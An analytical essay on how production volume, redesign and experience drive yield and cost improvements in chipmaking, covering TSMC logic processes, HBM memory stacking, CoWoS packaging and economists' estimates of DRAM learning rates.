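The data came from a Berkeley project that compared chip factories around the world and tracked the defect densities of new processes over time at makers of memory, logic and custom chips. A 1995 version of the analysis, summarised by Appleyard and colleagues, found that growth in volume alone did not determine how fast a process improved. Factories could speed up improvement by assigning more engineers to experiments and organised problem-solving. These engineers worked mainly on parametric defects, which occur when a step drifts outside its physical tolerances,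 rather than on defects from stray particles.

Volume still matters, because experiments need wafers and sales pay for the engineers. But this finding means that a factory with fewer orders could keep improving its yield if it kept its engineers on the problem. Engineers are also scarce, and Hatch and Mowery found that introducing a new process disrupted learning on existing ones because engineers switched to debugging the new one. If a halt delayed the next process, yields on the current one might even improve faster for a while.

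They also found that some knowledge is effectively lost when a process moves from development to manufacturing, because it is specific to the place where engineers gained it. Companies introduced new processes more successfully when they had a dedicated development factory, located it near the production factory and used the same equipment in both. How far this applies to TSMC is uncertain, because in the 1995 analysis these practices explained much less of the variation among makers of custom chips, many of which worked as foundries, making other companies' designs as TSMC does.

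Low yield early in production makes each working chip more expensive. Appleyard and colleagues simulated the cost of eight processes for 4-megabit memory chips, using the factories' actual yields and assuming every wafer cost $1,000. If every die had worked, each would have cost $15. One early entrant's poor yield added almost $14 per working chip compared with the best process at the time, and a process with an exceptionally bad start added more than $1,400. The gaps narrowed but remained after three years.

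Memory prices fell so quickly that entering the market late cost companies even more than low yields did. They therefore had good reason to start production before they fully understood a process. Some of the apparent learning from volume may be development work they had postponed.

### TSMC's defect-density curves

TSMC presented defect-density curves at its technology symposiums in 2020 and 2025, and the 2020 presentation included usable numbers. *‘Better Yield on 5nm than 7nm’* (Cutress, 2020) put the 5 nm process, N5, at 0.10 to 0.11 defects per cm² as volume production was ramping up. The older 7 nm process, N7, had reached 0.09 three quarters after its volume production began. By the Poisson formula, an 800 mm² die on N5 would have yielded 41% to 45% during that ramp, close to the bottom of Epoch's range for the B200.

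At the same stage of development, N5 had fewer defects than N7. Cutress suggests that a new printing method, extreme ultraviolet lithography (EUV), was partly responsible. One EUV step can replace four older ones, which leaves fewer chances to damage the wafer. That improvement came from the design of the process and the machines, so accumulated output on N5 can't explain it.

The 2025 chart covered N7, N5, the 3 nm N3 and the 2 nm N2, from three quarters before mass production to six quarters after. According to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC discloses N2 defect density*, defects fell substantially on all four as production ramped up, and N5 had the steepest early decline. The article first puts N2's defect density below that of all three predecessors, but later says it started above N5's and closely followed N3's. TweakTown's *TSMC's new 2nm node progressing smoothly* puts N2 level with N5 and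 ahead of N7 and N3. N2 was probably doing about as well as earlier processes, despite its new type of transistor.

On the same slide, TSMC named production volume and product diversity as the main drivers of faster improvement. TSMC knows its own factories better than any outsider, but it has a commercial interest in telling customers that its scale benefits them. The N2 curve can't confirm the claim about volume, because N2 was still two quarters from mass production and its improvement had come from development and trial runs. TSMC also plotted defects against time, so the chart does not show a learning rate per doubling of output.

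N2 has since entered volume production. According to Nenni (2026), in *Dr. Cliff Hou and the TSMC N2 Process Technology*, TSMC expects N2's first-year output to be 45% higher than N3's and reports a better yield learning curve despite the greater complexity. *TSMC says 2nm has four times as many tape-outs as 3nm* (Wang, 2026) reports that customers have submitted four times as many finished designs for N2 as they had for N3 at the same stage. This combination of higher volume, more variety and faster learning is what TSMC's explanation would predict. But Nenni also reports that TSMC uses generative AI to tune its processes. If such tools help engineers learn more from each wafer, yield will depend less on volume.

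TSMC's test chips show more clearly that yield can rise without volume, before a process has any commercial output. In April 2023 just over 50% of N2's SRAM test chips worked. A year later more than 80% did, and mass production was still more than a year away. The yield for A14, the 1.4 nm process due to enter mass production in the second half of 2028, rose from over 80% in April 2026 to nearly 90% in July, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC confirms significant yield and performance improvements in A14 update*. The share of chips that failed fell by almost half in those three months. SRAM is a block of repeating memory cells, and its yield is a poor guide to that of a finished processor.

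A14 may still have benefited from volume on N2. Tom's Hardware attributes part of A14's faster progress to the experience TSMC gained with the new transistors while developing and ramping up N2.

### The yield ceiling and the next process

Yield can't rise above 100%, so each further cut in defects saves less money. This table starts with a defect density four times the B200's estimated level and repeatedly halves it.

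| Defect density per cm² | Yield of 800 mm² die | Cost per pair of good dies | Saving from the last halving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.256 | 13% | $4,200 | |
| 0.128 | 36% | $1,500 | 64% |
| 0.064 | 60% | $900 | 40% |
| 0.032 | 77% | $700 | 23% |
| 0.016 | 88% | $610 | 12% |
| 0 | 100% | $540 | |

The top row is too pessimistic if defects cluster. Murphy's formula, which allows for clustering, gives a yield of 18% and a cost of about $3,000 for the pair, but the pattern is the same. Reducing defects can't bring the pair's cost below $540, its share of the cost of the wafer. For a B200 that starts at a 60% yield, eliminating defects would save $360, less than 6% of its estimated $6,400 production cost.

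The ceiling also means that a logic die can't follow Wright's law exactly, even if its defects do. Suppose defect density falls as a power of cumulative volume, D = D₁ · Z^(−β). The experience exponent for the cost of the die is then

α = β · A · D

and it shrinks as the defects disappear. If each doubling of volume removed 20% of defects, the next doubling would cut the cost of the B200's dies by about 10% and the one after that by 8%. The 1 cm² phone chip would become only about 1% cheaper. A learning rate measured early in the life of a process will therefore exaggerate the savings still to come.

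Factories usually stop well short of the theoretical limit. The companies in Leachman's survey could not bring the total loss on a 0.5 cm² die below 10 percentage points, even on mature processes. Improvement on N5 seems to have slowed too. Its defect density fell from about 0.105 per cm² in August 2020 to the 0.064 implied for the B200 some four years later, a reduction of about 1% a month. That is much slower than the early rates in the survey, though the comparison is rough because Epoch's 60% yield is an assumption and Nvidia uses a later version of the process.

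A new process starts again near the top of the table. It brings new steps and often new machines, and engineers must learn how these interact. Leachman found that both starting yield and mature yield declined between the 500 nm and 180 nm generations. The fastest companies took 16 months from the first wafer to cut yield loss to 50% at 350 nm, but 24 months at 180 nm. EUV printing also varies randomly at the scale of molecules, and SemiWiki reports that this variation increases as features shrink and can cause fatal defects.

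Some experience does carry over between process generations. Cabral and Leiblein (2001), in *Adoption of a Process Innovation with Learning‐by‐Doing*, found that chipmakers with production experience in the immediately preceding generation were more likely to adopt the next one, but found no evidence that experience with older generations helped. The study measured adoption, not yield, but it suggests that only a factory's fairly recent experience is useful.

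A newer process also raises the minimum cost of the dies. With perfect yield, two dies the size of the B200's would cost about $635 at Epoch's median price of $20,000 for a 3 nm wafer, compared with $540 on the B200's process. The newer process has to fit more computing into the same area to make up for its more expensive wafers.

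## How volume raises yield in memory stacks and packaging

A fatal flaw in a memory stack or a finished package ruins every good part already joined to the bad one, whereas a fatal flaw in a single logic die ruins only that die. The 192 gigabytes of memory on Nvidia's B200 come in eight stacks, each with eight DRAM dies on a base die. With the two logic dies, one package holds 74 pieces of silicon, so a small improvement at each joint can greatly increase the number of packages that work.

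### The arithmetic of a stack

Suppose a factory bonds dies one at a time, and each bond succeeds with probability s, independently of the others. A stack that needs n bonds then has a yield of

Y = s^n

A 12-layer stack has twelve DRAM dies above its base die, so it needs twelve bonds.

| Yield per bond | 8 layers | 12 layers | 16 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 85% | 78% | 72% |
| 99% | 92% | 89% | 85% |
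| 99.5% | 96% | 94% | 92% |

*Scaling the Memory Wall* (Patel, Xie and Bennett, 2025), a report from the research firm SemiAnalysis, gives the same rule. It puts the yield for twelve layers at 87% when each bond yields 99%, but 0.99 to the twelfth power is 88.6%.

Raising the yield of each bond from 98% to 99% makes a product with a single bond 1% cheaper, a 12-layer stack 11% cheaper, and a 16-layer stack 15% cheaper.

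Let f be the share of bonds that fail, and suppose it falls as a power of cumulative volume with exponent β. The experience exponent for the cost of the stack is then roughly

α = β · n · f

The number of bonds plays the same role here as die area does in the formula for logic dies. If each doubling of volume removed 20% of bonding failures, the next doubling would cut the cost of a 12-layer stack with a 2% failure rate per bond by about 5%, compared with 0.4% for a single bond. At a 1% failure rate, a doubling would cut the stack's cost by just over 2%.

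Tall stacks have somewhat lower yields than the formula predicts. Patel and colleagues explain that a slight tilt, harmless over a few layers, can grow large enough to ruin a taller stack.

A maker can also raise yield by building shorter stacks. On its earnings call of 28 October 2026, SK Hynix told investors that its supply plans allowed for a possible move from 12-layer HBM4 to 8-layer HBM4E, the next version (권 and 박, 2026, *SK하이닉스 "2029년까지 D램·HBM 완판…5년 넘는 계약도 요청*). Because supply is scarce, customers want more stacks from the same total capacity, according to a report on the same call (董, 2026, *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会*). If each bond succeeds 98% of the time, the shorter stack would also raise the yield from 78% to 85%. About 8% more of the good dies would then end up in working stacks, without any gain in experience.

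### From wafer to stack

HBM starts as a DRAM wafer. The factory etches narrow holes into it and fills them with metal to make through-silicon vias, which carry power and signals up the stack. The vias take up space. Patel and colleagues put SK Hynix's HBM3 at 0.16 gigabits per square millimetre and one of its DDR4 chips at 0.296, so HBM needs 1.85 times the area for the same capacity. By the Poisson formula, a defect density that gives the DDR4 die a 90% yield would give an HBM die of the same capacity an 82% yield.

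Workers then attach the wafer to a temporary carrier, and machines grind down its back until the ends of the vias show. Other machines add bumps to both faces. These tiny metal contacts join one die to the next. The top die needs no vias and has bumps on only one face.

The dies have to be very thin. JEDEC, the body that sets memory standards, raised the maximum stack height from 720 to 775 micrometres, the thickness of a single standard wafer. A 12-layer stack contains thirteen dies, which leaves an average of less than 60 micrometres for each die and the gap next to it. The top die is thicker than the rest, so the others get even less. Thin dies warp and break easily, so the rule change alone probably raised yields a little.

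Bonding machines then stack the dies. The vias are about 40 micrometres apart, so the machines must align each die to within a few micrometres or better. They must also press evenly. SK Hynix melts the solder in all the layers together and then moulds resin around the stack, a process called MR-MUF. Samsung and Micron use TC-NCF, in which they put a film between the dies and apply heat and pressure to each layer in turn. TC-NCF takes longer, and the pressure can damage bumps. The layer-by-layer formula describes TC-NCF better, because one bad heating step in MR-MUF could spoil many joints at once, which makes its failures less likely to be independent.

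Makers test the dies before stacking them and test the finished stack again. The first test keeps a bad die from ruining a whole stack. If 80% of the DRAM dies work and a factory stacks them untested, only 7% of its 12-layer stacks will have twelve good dies. If it discards the bad dies first, it has to start 15 dies for every stack instead of 12, which raises the cost of the dies by 25%.

No test catches every fault, and later steps can damage a die that passed. With a bonding yield of 99%, stack yield falls from 89% to 79% if 1% of the dies that go into stacks are bad. Engineers can therefore raise stack yield by improving the test as well as the bonding.

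Patel and colleagues think yield is a bigger problem in making the DRAM wafers than in stacking the dies. One difficulty is getting enough power to the upper dies. SK Hynix improved power delivery in its HBM3E by changing the design of the die. It spread the power vias around the die and increased their number almost sixfold, which cut the voltage loss on one supply line by up to 75%.

### Samsung and SK Hynix in 2026

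Samsung began mass production of HBM4 in February 2026 with a yield below 60%. By July, some in the industry put it at about 70%, according to 권 (2026), in *메모리 반도체 3사, 'HBM4 수율' 경쟁 점화…하반기 수익 판가름*. In August it reached 80%, a level Samsung had planned for the end of the year, according to TrendForce's *Samsung’s HBM4 Yield Reportedly Hits 80% as HBM Race Heats Up* (2026). Wang (2026), in *Samsung HBM4 yield nears 80%*, puts it just under 80%. These numbers come from industry sources, and Samsung has not published any of them.

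Raising yield from 60% to 80% cuts yield-dependent cost per good stack by a quarter. If a maker spends $300 on every stack it starts, each good stack costs $500 at a 60% yield and $375 at 80%. A perfect yield would lower the cost to $300, so the last 20 points would save $75, compared with $125 for the previous 20. Costs that arise after the final test don't change with yield.

The reports on SK Hynix's HBM4 yield are harder to reconcile. In August, industry insiders put it in the 80% range, according to TrendForce. On 6 November, *SK하이닉스 HBM4 수율 60%대 향상…삼성 추격에 생산 효율 높인다* (조, 2026) put it in the mid-60% range and described this as an improvement. Six days later, the newspaper Chosun Biz reported that it was above 70%, according to *消息称 SK 海力士 HBM4 良率已突破 70%* (杨, 2026).

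On its October call, SK Hynix told investors that its HBM4 yield was above plan, that it had raised its target, and that HBM3E had exceeded its planned mature yield, according to 권 and 박. It gave no percentage. It also described its yields as among the best in the industry, a claim that covered the whole process, from making the wafers to stacking and connecting the dies (박, 2026, *SK하이닉스 "커스텀 HBM 중요해져…주요 고객과 프로젝트 진행*). Companies have reason to present their yields well to investors, but the raised target is a more concrete sign of progress than the claim about industry rank.

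### What a yield figure covers

A yield figure for HBM can refer to the DRAM dies, the stacks assembled from tested dies, or the whole process. The overall yield is roughly the die yield multiplied by the stack yield. This table shows the overall yield for a 12-layer stack, which is the share of DRAM dies started that end up in working stacks.

| DRAM die yield | 98% per bond | 99% per bond | 99.5% per bond |
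|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 63% | 71% | 75% |
| 90% | 71% | 80% | 85% |
| 95% | 75% | 84% | 89% |

The table limits what Samsung's 80% can mean. Samsung builds HBM4 from 1c DRAM, its newest memory process, and 권 reports that the yield of this DRAM exceeded 80% early in 2026. If it was still about 80% in August, an overall yield of 80% would have required perfect stacking. So either the die yield had risen well above 80% by then, or Samsung's 80% covers only stacks built from dies that had already passed testing.

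If it counts only those stacks, the success rate of each bond improved less than the headline suggests. A 12-layer stack yields 60% when 95.8% of bonds succeed and 80% when 98.2% do. Samsung would still have had to eliminate more than half of its bonding failures.

The SK Hynix figures could also differ because they cover different steps. A die yield of 85% and a stack yield of 82% give a combined yield of about 70%, so the August figure could cover stacking alone and the later Chosun Biz figure the whole process. Nothing in the reports confirms this, but it is more believable than a fall of about 15 points between August and early November, when the company was raising its target.

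Even the figures for the DRAM dies conflict. Tsai and Chen, in *Samsung's HBM4 business shows promise as 1c DRAM yield nears 80%*, put Samsung's 1c yield near 80% before HBM4 production began. But in April 2026, TrendForce's *HBM4 Strategies Diverge* cited a Chosun Biz estimate below 60% for the DRAM used in HBM4. The lower figure may apply to dies with vias, which are larger and harder to make than ordinary DRAM on the same process. According to the TrendForce article, overall yield can fall in final assembly even while die yield improves.

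Measured yield also depends on the test. TweakTown's *Samsung's 1c DRAM yields leap* reports that, at an earlier stage of development, about 40% of 1c dies passed cold tests and 40% to 50% passed hot tests. For HBM4E, Financial News' *Samsung pushes HBM lead as HBM4E yield tops 70%* (2026) gives a yield from reliability tests, which differs from the share of stacks that work at the end of a production line.

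An HBM stack that passes every factory test counts as good in the maker's yield figure, but it can still fail in use. Patel and colleagues call HBM the leading cause of GPU failures in data centres.

### Causes of the HBM4 gains

권 attributes Samsung's progress partly to several months of experience in mass production, the explanation Wright's law would suggest. But TrendForce also points to improvements in Samsung's film-based bonding process, long a weakness, and to the higher yield of its 1c DRAM. 강 (2026), in *삼성 HBM4 수율 80%···'기술 추격'서 '물량 공세'로*, credits cooperation between departments and Samsung's turnkey system, in which one company supplies the memory, the base die and the packaging. An engineer there can trace a fault from the finished stack back to the wafer without data from another company.

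These causes overlap. Engineers may have improved the bonding process because mass production gave them more failures to study, or they may have developed the improvement beforehand and introduced it in production.

Much of the progress on the DRAM came before HBM4 production started. The cold-test yield of 1c dies rose from close to zero to 40% in a year, which TweakTown credits to a restructured design and process changes. SK Hynix also made fast progress before it had any commercial output. The test yield of its 12-layer HBM4 rose from 60% at the end of 2024 to 70% by February 2025, according to TrendForce's *SK hynix Fast-Tracks HBM4 Development, Reportedly Hits 70% Yield in 12-Layer Testing* (2025).

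That 70% is higher than the mid-60s figure for SK Hynix in November 2026, when the product was in mass production. The earlier figure probably came from a small number of carefully made stacks, so the comparison doesn't show that production experience failed to raise yield. Losses often rise when a factory moves from samples to volume, and production experience may then bring them down again.

Suppose practice caused all of Samsung's improvement in yield from 60% to 80%. If Samsung made the same number of stacks every month, its cumulative output grew sixfold from the end of February to the end of July. That is 2.6 doublings, so yield-dependent cost fell by about 11% per doubling. But Samsung was expanding fast, and planned to more than triple its HBM4 revenue in the third quarter. If output had tripled every quarter from the start, there would have been 4.2 doublings and the learning rate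 would be 7%. Counting trial production before February would mean fewer doublings and higher rates. These estimates depend too much on the assumptions to serve as a measured learning rate for HBM, and they would be too high if part of the improvement came from redesign.

SK Hynix's HBM4 production offers another rough test of whether yield depends on volume. In April 2026 the company was preparing to cut its HBM4 shipments for the year by 20% to 30% because Nvidia had delayed the Rubin platform, according to TrendForce. By October its HBM4 yield was ahead of plan. If the cut went ahead and the original plan assumed more output, yield rose faster than expected even though the company made fewer stacks. This is only weak evidence against a close link between volume and yield, because SK Hynix may have set itself an easy target. Samsung, however, was the first to mass-produce HBM4 and reportedly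 had the higher yield by the autumn, which is consistent with Wright's law.

Testing a change in bonding takes fairly few stacks. Suppose engineers want to know whether a new setting has cut bonding failures from 2% to 1.5%, and can tell which bond failed. They need about 5,500 bonds with each setting, or 460 twelve-layer stacks, before the difference is twice its standard error. Nvidia's Vera Rubin racks alone were using more than half a million stacks a month by the start of December 2026. At that rate, the two batches together equal little more than an hour of output. Much rarer failures would take far more stacks to test, as would faults that appear on only one bonding machine.

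When each stack spends less time in production, engineers can learn faster even if volume doesn't rise, because they see the result of one change sooner and can begin the next. In May 2024 SK Hynix's head of yield management, Kwon Jae-soon, told the Financial Times that the company had halved the time needed to mass-produce HBM3E and had almost reached its 80% yield target, according to Asia Business Daily's *SK Hynix Reveals Trade Secrets... "HBM3E Yield Approaching 80%"*.

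A maker's design choices also determine how much earlier experience it can use. SK Hynix built HBM4 from 1b DRAM, an older process it already knew how to run, and TrendForce credits this for the good early test yields. Samsung chose 1c, which uses EUV printing for more layers than rivals' processes do. It hoped for better performance and accepted more complexity and higher costs until yields matured. Ordinary DRAM can use the same underlying process, so engineers can learn something about HBM dies from making it, but much less about vias, thinning and bonding.

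Some of the experience belongs to the companies that make the equipment, and even SK Hynix, which had made more HBM than anyone, could not keep its line running without them. Until late 2024 the Korean firm Hanmi supplied all of SK Hynix's machines for thermal bonding. In April 2025, after SK Hynix had placed a large order with a competitor, Hanmi withdrew its service engineers. Patel and colleagues estimated that without those engineers SK Hynix would have had to stop shipping its main products within months, if not weeks. The machines on order from another supplier did not work for 12-layer HBM3E.

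### Two versions of CoWoS

The two versions of TSMC's packaging process differ in the base that carries the wiring. CoWoS-S uses one large piece of silicon, called an interposer. CoWoS-L replaces most of that silicon with an organic material and embeds small silicon bridges where neighbouring parts need dense connections.

The change makes larger packages practical. A lithography machine can print only about 850 mm² at a time, so TSMC has to join several exposures to make a large silicon interposer. The B200's logic dies cover about 1,600 mm², and Epoch AI counts 121 mm² for each of its eight memory stacks, so the chip needs a base of almost 2,600 mm² even without gaps between the parts.

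CoWoS-L adds bridges that TSMC must place accurately. It also combines materials that expand by different amounts when heated, which can warp a large package and break its connections. CoWoS-L costs more too, at an estimated $17,000 per packaging wafer compared with $12,000 for CoWoS-S.

More experience with CoWoS-S would save little. Epoch AI puts its yield at 95% to 99%, and going from the bottom of that range to the top would cut the cost of the dies and memory per good package by 4%. For the B200's CoWoS-L process, Epoch AI used a range of 65% to 95%, which leaves much more room for improvement.

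The wide range in package yield corresponds to small differences at each attachment step. The B200 package has two logic dies and eight memory stacks, for a total of ten main parts. If a package fails only when TSMC attaches one of these parts badly, a package yield of 65% means 95.8% of attachments succeed, and a yield of 95% means 99.5% do.

### The cost of a failed package

Each B200 package that fails its final test wastes about $3,800 of good dies and memory, because the connections are permanent by then. The cost of these parts per good package is $3,800 divided by the packaging yield.

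The cost of packaging also depends on yield, because TSMC does the same work on a package that fails. Epoch's estimate of $1,100 is already per good package, which at an 80% yield means $880 for each package started. The last column adds about $500 for the board, power parts and assembly, which come after the test and so aren't lost when a package fails.

| Packaging yield | Dies and memory per good package | Packaging per good package | Total cost of a B200 |
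|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | $5,850 | $1,350 | $7,700 |
| 80% | $4,750 | $1,100 | $6,350 |
| 95% | $4,000 | $930 | $5,430 |

At a 65% packaging yield, TSMC scraps about $2,050 of good dies and memory for every package that works, compared with $200 at 95%. Contracts determine whether Nvidia, TSMC or a memory maker pays for the scrap, but the cost to the industry is the same.

Raising packaging yield from 80% to 95% would save $920 per B200, or 14% of its production cost. Eliminating every defect on the logic dies would save $360 per package started. At an 80% packaging yield, that is $450 per working B200, just under half the saving from better packaging. Packaging yield matters more because packaging is the last step, so each failure destroys the memory makers' work as well as TSMC's.

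At $17,000 per packaging wafer, the assumed cost of $880 per package started implies about 19 packages per wafer. At most 26 would fit by area alone, and large rectangles leave much of a round wafer's edge unused, so 19 is plausible but could be a little high. If fewer fit, each failure would cost more.

Improving packaging yield saves more money as designers add memory. The B300 has 288 gigabytes, which would cost $4,320 at $15 per gigabyte. If its logic dies cost the same as the B200's, each package contains about $5,200 of dies and memory. Raising packaging yield from 80% to 95% would then save roughly $1,030 per working package, compared with $750 for the B200. The higher HBM prices forecast for 2027 would increase that difference.

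Higher packaging yields also let manufacturers build more accelerators from a limited supply of memory. Memory makers have to supply 125 sets of stacks for every 100 working accelerators at an 80% yield, but only 105 at 95%. The same number of stacks therefore goes into 19% more working accelerators.

### The Blackwell mask change

A mask change fixed Blackwell's low early yields in CoWoS-L, so that gain came from redesign rather than volume. Every chip made with the old mask had the same weakness, and making more of them would mainly have produced more scrap.

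Nvidia probably needed very little production to discover the problem. Suppose engineers expected 90% of packages to work and only 60% did. About 15 packages from each process would be enough to make the difference twice its standard error, and a single CoWoS-L wafer holds about that many. Finding the cause is harder and depends on examining failed packages closely, but a few wafers supply plenty of them.

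Volume may have contributed more to the later improvement in yields. In its model of chip supply, Epoch AI assumes that CoWoS-L yields improved through 2025, a year in which TSMC raised its total CoWoS capacity from about 39,000 wafers a month to 66,000. The remaining faults were presumably smaller and rarer, so engineers could see them only in large samples. TSMC has not published the measurements that would link yields to output.

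Time also limited this later progress, because a chip spends about eight weeks in packaging, final assembly and testing. If engineers had to wait for finished chips before trying the next change, they could complete only six or seven rounds a year.

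## Learning rates measured in memory chip production

The closest statistical evidence on how HBM makers learn comes from ordinary DRAM, because Dataquest, a market-research firm, recorded each maker's quarterly shipments from the 1970s onwards. Economists have used those records to estimate how fast costs fell and whose experience lowered them.

### The 28% figure

For years the standard estimate was that the cost of a chip fell 28% with each doubling of cumulative volume. In *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry* (1994), Irwin and Klenow traced this figure back through earlier sources. Baldwin and Krugman used it in a 1988 simulation of the memory trade, taking it from a 1983 report by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment. That report cited a 1974 *Business Week* article and a 1979 study by the US Department of Commerce. The Department had calculated the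 28% from data in a 1976 Morgan Stanley newsletter.

The data were annual figures for all integrated circuits from 1964 to 1975, at most twelve observations. The average price, adjusted for inflation, fell 28% with each doubling of units made. The Department treated this as a fall in cost and controlled for nothing else. The series also mixed many products and probably covered only American production.

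Some of those prices may have followed a learning curve because managers set them that way. Morris Chang, who later founded TSMC, ran the integrated-circuit business at Texas Instruments in the late 1960s. *International Spillovers of Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector* (Goldberg, 2025) quotes an interview in which he recalled working out a learning curve with the Boston Consulting Group. His division then cut prices every quarter, "even when the market did not demand lower price". If a large maker used the curve to set its prices, those prices can't independently confirm the curve's slope.

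Other early estimates used equally little data. Irwin and Klenow list learning rates of 24% for digital circuits from nine annual observations, 19% for the 1-kilobit (1K) DRAM from seven, and 7% for the 4K DRAM from six.

### Cost inferred from price and market share

Irwin and Klenow had much more data, with quarterly figures from 1974 to 1992 on the average price of each DRAM generation and the shipments of 32 firms. The data covered seven generations, from 4 kilobits to 16 megabits, and a separate 5-volt version of the 16-kilobit chip. On average, 18 firms made each type. The sample excluded companies such as IBM that made DRAM only for their own use.

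They had no cost data, so they inferred each firm's cost from the market price and its market share. They assumed that each firm chose how much to make, given its rivals' output, and that all firms sold at one price. A firm with a large share has more to lose from flooding the market, because the lower price applies to everything it sells. It therefore holds back output and earns a higher margin. If s is its market share, then

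cost = price × (1 − s/1.8)

The 1.8 is the elasticity of demand, the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1%. At a price of $10, a firm with 36% of the market has an inferred cost of $8, and a firm with 9% has a cost of $9.50.

The correction for market share matters because a single firm typically introduced each generation, and up to 20 rivals followed. Under the formula, cost is 44% of the price for a sole seller and 97% with 18 equal firms. New competitors could therefore cut the price by 54% with no change in cost, and a learning curve fitted to uncorrected prices would include that whole drop as learning.

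The formula gives a firm's net cost, which is its current cost minus the value of the experience it gains. Each chip made today makes later chips cheaper, so a firm may sensibly sell its first chips for less than they cost to make. Irwin and Klenow's full model separated the current cost from this future saving, while their simplified model assumed that the net cost followed the experience curve. The simplified model gave more precise results, but Irwin and Klenow expected it to understate learning and overstate how much firms learn from each other.

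| DRAM generation | Price regressed on world output | Full model | Simplified model | Simplified model with time trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4K | 20.4% | 21.4% | 21.5% | 22.0% |
| 16K | 24.0% | 27.1% | 28.7% | 20.1% |
| 16K, 5-volt | 18.3% | 14.9% | 14.0% | 18.5% |
| 64K | 22.9% | 22.9% | 22.9% | 22.1% |
| 256K | 20.6% | 19.8% | 19.6% | 21.3% |
| 1M | 16.5% | 17.0% | 18.4% | 1.3% |
| 4M | 20.2% | 25.7% | 18.7% | 31.5% |
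| 16M | 16.0% | 10.3% | 16.0% | 6.7% |

In the full model, the learning rate ranges from 10% to 27% and averages 20%. The estimates for the 256K and 16M chips are too imprecise to rule out zero learning. The choice of elasticity has little effect on the simplified model's average, which was 19.6% with an elasticity of 1.4 and 20.1% with 2.2.

The crude price regressions also average 20%, which is a little surprising. Irwin and Klenow attribute this to two errors that offset each other. Shrinking margins make the learning rate in a price curve look higher than it is. But the price regressions also assume that a firm learns as much from a rival's chip as from its own, which overstates the firm's experience and so understates the rate.

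The last column, which adds a time trend, is less reassuring. The average learning rate falls only to 18%, and the estimates for the 4K, 64K and 256K chips barely change, but the rate for the 1M chip falls to almost zero and the rate for the 4M chip rises to 31.5%. Because output rose over time, the regression could not reliably separate the effect of output from the effect of time for the newer chips.

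### Learning from rivals

To measure spillovers, Irwin and Klenow defined a firm's experience as a weighted sum:

experience = own output + a × domestic rivals' output + b × foreign rivals' output

All three outputs are cumulative. In the simplified model, a averaged 0.28 and b 0.32. A firm therefore learned about three times as much from making a chip itself as from a rival making one, whether the rival was domestic or foreign.

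Many Americans at the time feared that Japanese firms learned faster and kept the knowledge within Japan. Irwin and Klenow found no general Japanese advantage in learning speed, and their estimates of spillovers within Japan were too imprecise to show whether the knowledge stayed there. They also could not tell how knowledge spread between firms. Engineers may have spread it by changing jobs or by talking to engineers at other firms. Joint venture partners did not seem to learn more from each other than from other firms.

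Even at a weight of 0.3, rivals' output adds a lot to a firm's experience, because together they usually make far more chips than it does. Take a firm that has made 20% of all the chips of one generation. Its experience is 0.20 + 0.3 × 0.80 = 0.44, and only 45% of that comes from its own production. At a learning rate of 20%, its cost would fall by about 11% if it doubled its cumulative output while its rivals made nothing. It would fall by the full 20% only if the whole industry doubled its cumulative output. An industry-wide cut in output would therefore slow each firm's learning more than a cut to that firm alone.

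Under a 1986 trade agreement with the United States, the Japanese government pressed its chipmakers to produce less. Irwin and Klenow found that, from the third quarter of 1987, the effect was like a 25% rise in Japanese producers' costs for the 64K and 256K chips. The effect was much smaller for the 1M chip, which was just entering production. Irwin and Klenow inferred costs from prices, so the 25% figure may reflect only restricted supply rather than less efficient factories.

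### A new curve for each generation

Irwin and Klenow next added the previous generation's output to the sum, with a separate weight. The weight was large enough to matter in only two of seven cases. A 4K chip counted as 0.36 of a 16K chip, and a 256K chip as 0.13 of a 1M chip. The estimate for the 64K chip was 0.31 but too imprecise to rely on, and the remaining estimates, including those for the two most recent generations, were practically zero. The industry's history fits these results, since seven firms with no DRAM experience entered the market with the 64K chip while five established firms left.

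This is their most important result for a halt, because it determines how long the effect of lost volume would last. Suppose makers have produced 100 million units of an old memory chip and 1 million of its successor. If the old units count fully toward experience with the new chip, making another million of the new chip adds about 1% to total experience and, at a learning rate of 20%, cuts its cost by about 0.3%. If the old units don't count at all, the same million doubles experience and cuts the cost by 20%.

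Without carry-over of learning between generations, output lost today raises the cost of the current generation but not of later ones. DRAM generations lasted three to five years, so the increase would be temporary. But a new generation also gains nothing from the huge volumes made before it, and its first few doublings of cumulative output lower its cost a great deal.

Irwin and Klenow tested only whether making old chips counts as experience on a new chip's learning curve. Their model also gave each firm its own starting cost in each generation, so a head start from earlier work could appear as a lower starting cost instead of a spillover. The weak spillovers they found therefore don't rule out a US government working group's 1987 argument that DRAM experience gave later chips better starting yields.

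### Contrary estimates for memory

*The Learning Curve in the Production of Semiconductor Memory Chips* (Gruber, 1992) found no significant learning in DRAM once the regression included current output and time, according to Irwin and Klenow. Current output captures economies of scale, which lower costs only while a factory is busy. If Gruber was right, most of the apparent learning in DRAM came from economies of scale, the passage of time, or both. But Gruber used industry-wide data, which provide much less information than the records of 32 firms.

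Irwin and Klenow also report a learning rate of 36% estimated by the economist Flamm, about twice their own estimate for the 1M chip over its whole life. Flamm's estimate covers the six largest makers of that chip over four quarters in 1988 and 1989, when factories were thought to be running at full capacity. With capacity fixed, a rise in chip shipments should reflect better use of the same equipment, so Flamm didn't need to infer cost from price. But the sample has only 24 quarterly observations, and any capacity that makers did add would look like learning.

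Ralph Siebert raised a different objection, to models that treat each chip generation as a separate business. Most DRAM makers sell two or three generations at once, and each extra 256K chip takes some sales from the same firm's 64K and 1M chips. The firm therefore has reason to hold back output, and researchers who use such models mistake this restraint for something else.

Estimated learning rates clearly depend on whether chip generations are modelled together or separately, but the direction of the effect is inconsistent and could not be predicted in advance. For the 64K chip, Siebert (2002), in *Learning by doing and multiproduction effects over the life cycle*, estimated a learning rate of 28% with the generations modelled together and 51% with them modelled separately. For the 256K chip, Siebert (2010), in *Learning-by-Doing and Cannibalization Effects at Multi-Vintage Firms*, found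 a higher rate with the generations together (20.9%) than separately (11.7%), though the difference was significant only at about the 10% level. An earlier version, Siebert's *Multiproduct Firms, Learning by Doing and Price-Cost Margins*, also found higher learning with the generations together.

The 2002 paper described its 28% estimate as very reasonable because it matched the Office of Technology Assessment's figure. That figure goes back to the Morgan Stanley newsletter, so the match adds no evidence for the estimate. The paper's finding that learning was fastest early in a chip's life is more reliable, and it fits what the arithmetic of yield would predict.

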